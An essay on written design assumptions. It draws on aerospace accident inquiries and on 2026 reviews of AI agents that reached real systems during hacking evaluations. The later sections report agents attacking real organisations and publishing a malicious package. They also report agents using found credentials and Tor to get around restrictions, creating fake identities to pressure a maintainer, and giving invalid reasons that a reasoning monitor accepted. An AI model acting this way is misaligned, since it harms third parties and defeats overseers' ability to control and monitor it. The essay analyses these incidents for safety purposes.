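The SWE-chat collection contains 11.6 million logged events, or roughly 650 per session. Logs of this length are easier to store than to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises several studies of how people check such logs. In one set of studies, participants found basic logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to verify, and an interface meant to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. In another study, 17 developers described spot-checking and relying on rules of thumb. Spot checks could easily miss a single changed credential among 650 events.

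Logs can also contain passwords, customer data and anything else that the agent read. Before releasing their collection, Baumann and colleagues used one program to remove personal information and another to remove credentials. Such filters can miss an unusual password, which is a serious mistake in an append-only ledger that every colleague receives. They can also remove evidence. If a filter replaces every credential with the same placeholder, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent used the read-only or the read-write credential. *Soei* (2026) adds that session logs are incomplete, differ between vendors and change format without notice, so an auditor may struggle to read a log that is several years old.

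Reasoning that nobody shared with the agent is the hardest to recover. Apart from cases where Rekal chose the wrong search method, Guo traced every failed answer to something never stated during a session. Such gaps could become more common as people delegate more. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The agent's own reasoning is often missing too, because many commercial models don't expose it, and little more than a third of the sessions include any.

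Suppose a programmer types only "give the support bot write access" and the agent does it. The log will contain her request and the edit, but not why she wanted the change or that she was counting on the sandbox having no route to the internet. A capture tool cannot recover either later. If the agent had asked what she was relying on before it changed the permission, she could have answered in a sentence, and the log would have contained a dated record of her answer.

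## Accident inquiries that turned on design assumptions

A dated record of a designer's assumptions matters for safety only if somebody can use it later. The best public evidence on this comes from aerospace, where official inquiries have examined design documents as well as wreckage. Investigators traced the losses of a rocket, a military patrol aircraft and two airliners to assumptions that engineers or managers had made.

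### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. It veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The inquiry board, chaired by Lions, traced the loss to software that had no use after lift-off (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measured its movement and orientation for the main computer. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch. It calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The integer format has a much smaller range, from −32,768 to 32,767. On flight 501 the horizontal bias rose above that range and the conversion failed. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification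 required after any such error.

The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer interpreted the primary unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The developers had looked for conversions that might fail like this and found seven variables at risk. They protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these variables either had physical limits or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this.

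The assumption that the horizontal bias could not exceed its limit was correct for Ariane 4, the rocket that already used this software, because of its path in the first 40 seconds. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification. Engineers who tested the unit against that specification therefore had no reason to try the new trajectory, although a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

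The alignment software was still running in flight for a reason that also no longer applied. More than ten years earlier, the Ariane designers had let it run past liftoff so that they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in the last few seconds. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the team kept it so that the rocket would have the same software as Ariane 4.

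The board found nothing in the source code that pointed to a justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. It concluded that, given the volume of project documents, the agreed assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The same report praised the programme's documents for their completeness and traceability. Evidently, a reviewer who doesn't know to look for an assumption can miss it even in a good archive.

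A comment beside the conversion might have helped, depending on what it contained. "Safe on Ariane 4's trajectory" would have given an outside reviewer an obvious reason to ask whether the conversion was also safe on Ariane 5's. But the board also found that the developers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off, so they might honestly have written only that the safety margin was large. The reviewer would then have had to ask what the margin depended on.

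The board recommended that the programme identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software and its justification documents, and give those documents the same attention as the code. It also wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of arguments rather than check that verifications had been done.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft caught fire while flying a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site. According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the recovery party took photographs and retrieved recording equipment, but most of the wreckage later disappeared.

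The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to review the wider causes. His terms of reference, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, included how organisations compile safety cases. He had no statutory powers and worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some ministry staff, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought his conclusions and his readiness to name those at fault left no doubt about his independence.

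The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years before it had a safety case of this kind. BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. BAE Systems identified and assessed the hazards, and the project team then dealt with those that remained.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had finished its share of the Nimrod safety case with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open" and about 30% "unclassified". For many of them, the company recommended only further work. One open entry, hazard H73, concerned fire in a part of the aircraft where leaking fuel could meet a very hot air duct. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fire on Nimrod XV230 had probably started this way, after fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling.

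He found that the company had not told its customer at the handover meetings how much of the work it had left open, and that the project team had signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. The team later rated H73 as tolerable. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

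Haddon-Cave attributed the safety case's failings to a belief, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for three decades. People who hold that belief treat hazard analysis as paperwork and an open entry as something to tidy up before the deadline. Critics of safety cases as a method have cited the Nimrod ever since, but the belief would probably have undermined any other form of assessment too.

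Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fleet completes *n* flights without a particular kind of fire, the risk per flight could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a hypothetical fleet with 15,000 such flights, that upper limit is one fire in 5,000 flights. This calculation also holds only if the flights are alike. The RAF added air-to-air refuelling to the Nimrod in 1982, during the Falklands War, so earlier flights could not have tested the combination of refuelling overflow and hot duct.

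The safety case listed the open hazards, but it had no entry for the belief that the aircraft was safe, which somebody could have challenged. Anyone who read the full reports could have seen the hazards, just as anyone who reads the support agent's record can see "None" beside A3, the assumption that no internal service forwards traffic to the internet. Accurately recording that nobody has tested something does little good if the person who signs the document doesn't read it, or reads it and assumes that all is well.

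Haddon-Cave needed the hazard log entries to establish that engineers had identified this danger before the accident and that officials had then closed it on paper, which is a different failure from not having thought of it. Even complete wreckage could only have shown him where the fire started. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told Parliament that he would create a military aviation authority and change how the ministry managed airworthiness, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

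### Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had MCAS, a flight-control function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was meant to act when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

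Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions that the company made about such failures:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could override it with the ordinary controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
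- They would immediately trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. They were therefore known within the industry.

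The guidance also contained a figure for time. FAA instructions for test flights typically allow one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other countries' or regions' authorities, explains how this figure entered the design. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

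0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without trouble. The Lion Air crew took about eight seconds to respond, and so did the crew that had the same fault on the previous flight, as NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reported. At the same rate, eight seconds gives 2.16 degrees.

The panel found no study that supported the FAA's figures, but it found several in which pilots took much longer, including one by NASA with working airline pilots. Unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect a fault.

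Boeing tested pilots' responses to the failure in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but had little else to deal with. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many signals at once would affect pilots' responses.

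### How far Boeing updated the MCAS assessments

MCAS also changed during development. In 2012 Boeing presented it to the FAA as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds, in two lines among 482 slides, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds. Its new limit was 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings quoted by AirInsight. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would take just over nine seconds to reach that limit. According to the flight recorders, the first movement lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one.

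Boeing analysed the effects of failures for Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. It added low speeds in Revision D during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore did not require a new assessment.

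Boeing reassessed the severity of the fault but kept its assumptions about how pilots would respond. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigation agency, describes the reassessment. Simulator pilots tried the full low-speed movement and rated it "minor", and Boeing kept the overall rating of "major" that it had given the high-speed case. Its engineers decided that a three-second movement at low speed did not need a simulator test. "Major" is the second lowest of four ratings, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and it did not require Boeing to carry out its more rigorous failure analysis.

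Boeing assumed that the crew would restore the trim after each false activation of MCAS, so it concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

Few people outside Boeing could question its assumptions about MCAS. The company kept the important ones in internal coordination sheets, separate from its requirements database, and sent the FAA only a summary of the hazard assessment, which arrived too late to influence the design. FAA staff involved in flight tests knew that MCAS had changed, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General that they had not known, Courthouse News reported. The office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process,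 but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS.

### Three ways a recorded assumption fails

The Ariane assumption was hard to find, officials never properly tested the assumption that the Nimrod was safe, and Boeing did not revisit its assumptions about pilots when it gave MCAS more authority. These failures overlap, since the Ariane partners also failed to revisit their decision when the rocket changed, and the FAA would have struggled to find Boeing's coordination sheets. But each failure needs a different precaution, and a team that guards against one can still fail in the other ways.

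In the support agent's case, A3 would be hard to find if the network team kept it in its own files, because a programmer changing the agent's tools would have no reason to look there. A link from the configuration file would help, but it would not replace the missing test, which requires someone to try to reach the internet through each internal service. One successful test would not be enough, since another team could add a forwarding service the following week. The record's "review when" line does not mention new services on the network, so a team that followed it would still miss that change.

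Previous use took the place of evidence in all three designs. The Ariane partners relied on software that had worked on Ariane 4, and the Nimrod team relied on 30 years of flying. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new because a version of it was already flying on a military tanker, although the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the differences were important. A reviewer who finds an entry such as "proven on the previous system" should therefore ask how the new system differs. The same panel found that Boeing had argued for exceptions to newer rules partly on the assumption that MAX pilots would have experience of the previous 737. Some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and a reviewer could have checked the assumption from public information.

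### What the records gave investigators

Physical evidence was enough to explain how two of these failures happened. The Ariane board recovered both inertial units, read the memory of the one that failed last and reproduced the fault in simulation. The 737 recorders showed each movement of the stabiliser and each response by the crew. Investigators could not have learned from any of this that engineers had examined the horizontal bias and deliberately left it unprotected, or that Boeing had allowed four seconds for a response.

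Routine records were often the most useful. The panel had only two weeks with the certification documents, but Boeing's revision letters allowed it to identify the version at which the documented analysis stopped. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had far more material, about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, according to its Democratic staff's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Most people who audit an AI agent will lack the time or legal authority to collect so much, so they will depend more on how well the builder has organised the record.

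Investigators also had to rely on explanations that people gave after the accident. People told the Ariane board that some variables were left unprotected because of the 80% workload target. Boeing explained its "major" rating to the NTSB in a 2019 presentation. These accounts may be accurate, but they are weaker evidence of what engineers thought at the time than the coordination sheets are, and a company explaining a fatal crash has strong reasons to choose its words carefully. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard that the authorities had agreed to leave an aircraft-level safety assessment out of the certification plan, but it had no record to check this against, and the only evidence of an agreement was that the authorities had accepted the plan.

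### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries cannot show how often a recorded assumption prevents an accident, because governments set them up only after something has gone badly wrong. If an engineer in 1995 had read a colleague's note about a variable, checked it against the new trajectory and added the missing protection, there would have been no explosion for a board to investigate. Lions remarks that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures, but he does not say how many of those somebody caught because of a written assumption.

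Hindsight also makes the decisive entry stand out more than it did at the time. Haddon-Cave knew which hazard to look up, but the project team had a long list of hazards, most of which never caused a fire. His view that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230 is plausible, since H73 was already on the list, but nobody can test it. The 737 panel was more cautious, writing that closer FAA involvement would "likely" have led to a safer design.

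A fairer test would start from recorded assumptions instead of accidents. Researchers could sample these from many projects, including ones without accidents, and check whether anyone challenged each assumption, what they found and whether the design changed as a result. They would also need to compare similar projects without such records, because good engineers catch some wrong assumptions anyway.

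## Incident reviews of AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026 several AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, or tried to, during tests of their hacking ability. The organisations that ran the tests published their own reviews, some within days. Two of the cases depended on what people had believed or decided about internet access. Anthropic and a company that built tests for it wrongly thought that their agents had no access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents access on purpose.

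Both organisations were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag". To measure the models' full capabilities, the testers had switched off safeguards that block hacking in the public versions. The main remaining protections for outsiders were the models' own training and the limits on where an agent could connect.

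### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, supplied the environment each time.

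The machines had a live internet connection, although the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until the July search. In one incident, which spanned four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

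Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day the search began and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic had not noticed the incidents before the search either, although the earliest of these runs dated from April.

The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set from runs with internet access that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

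Anthropic reported this incident on 9 September, along with the results of a much wider scan. It had checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Irregular had built all four evaluations.

A register of test environments that recorded who built each one and when somebody last tested its isolation could have shortened this work. Reviewers could have started with the untested environments. A register that recorded only what staff believed about each environment's isolation might have made the search worse, because staff would have listed these environments as offline and reviewers might have skipped them.

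### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

In its July report, Anthropic first attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and later to a misconfiguration that neither had known about. A misunderstanding suggests that the two companies had different ideas of what they had agreed, for example that one of them thought the exercise needed internet access, whereas a misconfiguration suggests that both wanted the environment sealed and somebody got a setting wrong. Both could be true if an engineer left the connection open because the agreement was unclear.

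Irregular has not publicly explained how the internet connection came to be open. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that access was "unintentionally made available", but also that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. It gives more detail about the company name. Irregular's engineers usually check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but the initial review missed this match because the site was not widely known. Irregular now wants to repeat such checks before each run, since somebody can register a matching name at any time.

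The two explanations call for different precautions. A written specification approved by both companies would have dealt with a misunderstanding, but it would not necessarily have prevented an engineer from misconfiguring the system. A connection test just before the run would have exposed the problem in either case. Irregular is planning to work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting each exercise's set-up, assumptions and parameters. Advocates of design rationale have recommended recording such information since the 1980s, but they also recommend recording rejected options, which the plan doesn't mention.

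### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

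- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
- Confirm that the agent can solve the task in principle, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look outside its limits.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope.
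- Monitor each run as it happens, using a monitor that has the same statement of scope, and end the run if the agent goes beyond it.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, writing "You should not access the internet" in a prompt rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not the network is sealed. The second wording states the testers' assumption as fact, and if that assumption is false, it gives the agent a reason to treat every real website as part of the simulation.

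The wording also matters to an investigator. An agent that uses the internet after being told not to has broken a rule, but if it was told there was no internet access, the investigator has to work out how the agent interpreted the contradiction.

Instructions alone are not a strong barrier. In its September assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, from points near its harmful actions. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed. Without a reminder it never stopped. The original run had more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have been far back in the context. The test may understate how well instructions work, because the model was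 already pursuing a harmful plan, and a clear rule at the start might have kept it from forming one.

*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government published on 12 November, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing emergency shutdowns.

### UK AISI's deliberate internet access

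In July, UK AISI was comparing a new simulated network with one it already used. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

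UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, the agent created fake identities and used them to pressure a project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

None of the agents had broken out of the sandbox, because UK AISI normally allowed internet access in its cyber tests. It said it did this to give agents conditions like those of a capable human attacker and to let them download the tools they needed. A short list of approved download sites might have been enough for the tools, while imitating an attacker could require much more access. Both reasons come from an account written after the incident. A record from when UK AISI made open access its normal practice could show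 which reason mattered more, and whether anyone had considered a list of approved sites.

UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A second assumption was also out of date. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

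Mistakes in some of the prompts also contributed, because they led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents went beyond the scope in some runs where they had the right instructions.

UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of treating it as the default. When access is the default, a team can run a new model with an open connection without anybody deciding that it should. If staff write the justification down, it is a contemporaneous record of the decision. They could still copy the previous test's justification without thinking about the new model, so how well the rule works depends on whoever approves the request.

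By 1 October, UK AISI had tightened its network controls, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations, and was resuming most of them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) also describes work on how the institute makes decisions about risk during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

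### What a written record would have needed

Anthropic's belief that the environments were offline was false in every affected run, regardless of the model. UK AISI's judgement may have been reasonable when staff made it, but it became unsafe as the models improved. The table shows an invented example of a record that each organisation could have kept.

| | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
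| Entry | An agent cannot reach the internet from any machine or account in the exercise. | For the models tested so far, open internet access is worth the risk. |
| Owner | A named engineer at Irregular, and somebody at Anthropic who has to see the test result. | Somebody outside the test team who can refuse access. |
| Test | Try to reach outside addresses from every machine, with every credential an agent could find. | Watch trial runs of each new model, ready to stop them. |
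| Review when | Before every evaluation. | Anyone adds a more capable model, removes a safeguard or makes the task harder. |

Anthropic's staff had written the assumption "no internet access" into the prompt of every affected run. This was not enough, because nobody was responsible for checking it and there was no test result.

The test would also have had to check for indirect routes to the internet. In the runs with the shared company name, the agent's container had a direct internet connection, which a single attempt to reach an outside address would have revealed. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, so the same attempt from its starting machine might have failed and given false confidence that it was isolated. The support agent's record lists direct and indirect routes separately, as A2 and A3.

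Watching a few runs would have been a poor test for Anthropic and a good one for UK AISI. Irregular put the frequency of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so a team could have watched for weeks and seen nothing. UK AISI already knew that the connection was open and needed to know how the agents would use it. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten trial runs would have been

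1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The true figure is probably lower, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online. The result also depends on the model. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no out-of-scope actions in a combined 44 runs, so trial runs with those models would have given no warning about Mythos 5. The review should therefore happen when the model changes, because a review scheduled by date could easily come after the new model's first test.

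This trigger would be easier to act on than the ones in the support agent's record, because a team chooses which new model to test and can hardly miss the change. But a review might still have approved the access. UK AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this severity, and Anthropic's own checks before releasing Mythos 5 had not revealed it either. Reviewers would have had to refuse access because they did not know what the model would do, and that refusal is harder to insist on than one based on a known danger.

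### Threat models that overlooked outsiders

In most threat models, the attacker is outside the organisation and the organisation's own systems need protection. The support agent's record follows this pattern, with customers listed in A4 as the likely attackers. In the 2026 tests, however, the agent itself harmed third parties.

Anthropic acknowledged that an environment containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, but concluded that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even without access to sensitive information. Irregular observed that most security systems protect an organisation from attackers, and that few tools protect third parties from an agent inside the organisation. UK AISI's precautions had the same limit. Its sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

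A written threat model might have exposed the omission if it had listed each group that an agent could harm and what protected that group. For "people and companies on the internet", Anthropic's testers would have had to name the sealed network. UK AISI's testers would have had to name the model's training or write that there was no protection. The Australian guidance asks organisations to work out how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access. A reviewer could compare the answers with what an agent later did.

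### What the reviewers relied on

Transcripts provided most of the evidence in both reviews. Anthropic found its incidents by searching them, and UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. The transcripts were good evidence of what the agents did and in what order. From them, Anthropic could identify the action at which Mythos 5 first reached the internet and the part of the run where it settled on its plan.

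They were much less reliable about why the incidents happened. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew the strong form of this claim because it rested only on what Claude said it believed. By then, Anthropic had shown each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding history, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model's reasoning showed clear recognition of signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions.

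Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that they might be real, but was about as likely to keep attacking. It abandoned its original route only when Anthropic added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured its plan, but found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading.

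Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying its test in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models and warned that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

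Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after a run. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Network evidence does not depend on the agent's explanations, but UK AISI was fortunate to get an alert, because its monitoring was general and not designed to watch the test. The agent triggered the alert by using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The out-of-scope behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Since the agents were allowed on the internet, ordinary web traffic might not have drawn attention.

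### Whether monitoring would have been enough

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have lumped together incidents with different causes. He told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said.

His argument is a serious challenge to the case for written records. A monitor that cut off any unexpected connection would have stopped the Irregular runs even if nobody had written down any assumptions, and it would also have worked against mistakes nobody had thought to record. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. An organisation that could have only one of the two should choose monitoring over written records.

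A monitor needs to know what the agent is allowed to do. Irregular points out that in a hacking test, the permitted activity also looks like an attack, and existing tools flag most of it. A rule such as "no outside connections" is simple to enforce. But in the UK AISI case, outside connections were allowed, so the monitor would have needed to know that they were for downloading tools and not for contacting people. A record of why the agent had access would have supplied that distinction.

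### Human decisions that the reviews leave unexplained

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that describing an AI as "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made an incident possible. The published reviews are much more detailed about the models than about those decisions. Anthropic examined the activity inside Mythos 5 and replayed its run from many points, but its July report and Irregular's account leave several basic questions open:

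- What had the two companies agreed about internet access, and had anyone written it down?
- Whose job was it to check the connection?
- Did anybody test it before the January incident, and did the settings change afterwards?

UK AISI was more open about its mistake, but its announcement did not give the date of its original judgement or name the models it covered. UK AISI wrote that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, but did not explain why these tests were an exception. Somebody may have decided that realism required the exception, or the tests may have kept an older arrangement, and the two causes would need different remedies.

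The later technical work was not meant to answer these questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* covers only alignment's role in the incident, and the September assessment concentrates on the alignment of Anthropic's models. Both organisations cover security in separate publications, which mainly describe what they have changed.

Anthropic said that it follows a blameless approach to incident reviews and was treating the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A blameless review encourages staff to speak freely, which matters because Horner and Atwood named fear of blame as a reason people leave things out of a record. A company can still publish what people decided and when. By referring to "the engineer who approved the network settings", for example, it can give other testers the information they need without exposing anyone.

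For now, outsiders also have to rely on the organisations' own accounts of what they believed. Irregular wrote that at the time of the design it believed the company name was fictional, and Anthropic wrote that neither party knew of the open connection. Both statements are plausible, and the name check could easily have missed an obscure website. But they are reconstructions made afterwards, and neither company has published a document from the time to support them. Anthropic learned not to treat its model's stated beliefs as proof of what the model believed, and reviewers should be equally careful with a company's statements about its own beliefs.

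### METR's reviews and Irregular's findings

Independent reviewers might obtain such documents. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with an extension possible if both agreed. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to Anthropic's employees, who could share confidential information. UK AISI wrote in August that it also intended to work with METR and was still discussing the scope. METR had apparently published no findings on either case by early December 2026.

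Access to employees is the most promising part of the agreement for answering questions about human decisions, especially if those employees can produce dated messages or specifications. Some of the relevant people presumably work for Irregular, but Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions only Anthropic staff.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviews another of the summer's incidents and concerns OpenAI's agents. Its title suggests that it emphasizes the agents, as the companies' own reviews do.

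METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is not about the incidents, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and did so. METR could still report its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. If similar terms apply to the incident review, readers may learn METR's conclusion about the network decision without seeing the documents behind it.

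Irregular has published part of its findings, mainly about the incident with the shared company name. It traces that incident to a single scenario, while Anthropic's first three incidents each came from a different scenario. Irregular says its audit is still in progress and has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

### What agent incident reviews should collect

Before these incidents, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had recommended activity logs so that investigators could trace a harm to its source. It distinguishes between logs kept by an agent's deployer and logs kept by a tool provider. Both would have been useful for investigating the malicious package, because Anthropic had the agent's transcript and the package registry could see what the agent uploaded. The paper also acknowledges that more detailed logs cost more, take more expertise to analyse and create greater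 privacy risks.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an incident report list each tool's version, the information or services it gives access to, and whether it requires a login or key. It also proposes that developers keep further details, including how the agent gained access, for example with a user's credentials, with the developer's, or by creating an account. Mythos 5 created an account at the package registry, but it got online with credentials it found in the exercise, so a useful form would also need an entry for found credentials. The paper notes that some of the information it asks for may not be evident from activity logs.

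*Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026) separates several ways tool use can go wrong. A tool can malfunction, or the agent can choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong details or use tools in an unsuitable order. The paper also calls for the identity behind each tool call, meaning the account or credential the agent used. That would help an investigator tell whether somebody had given the agent too much access or the agent had got around a control. In the support agent's case, it would show whether an order was changed through the read-only credential, which would defeat A1, or through a read-write one that a programmer had added.

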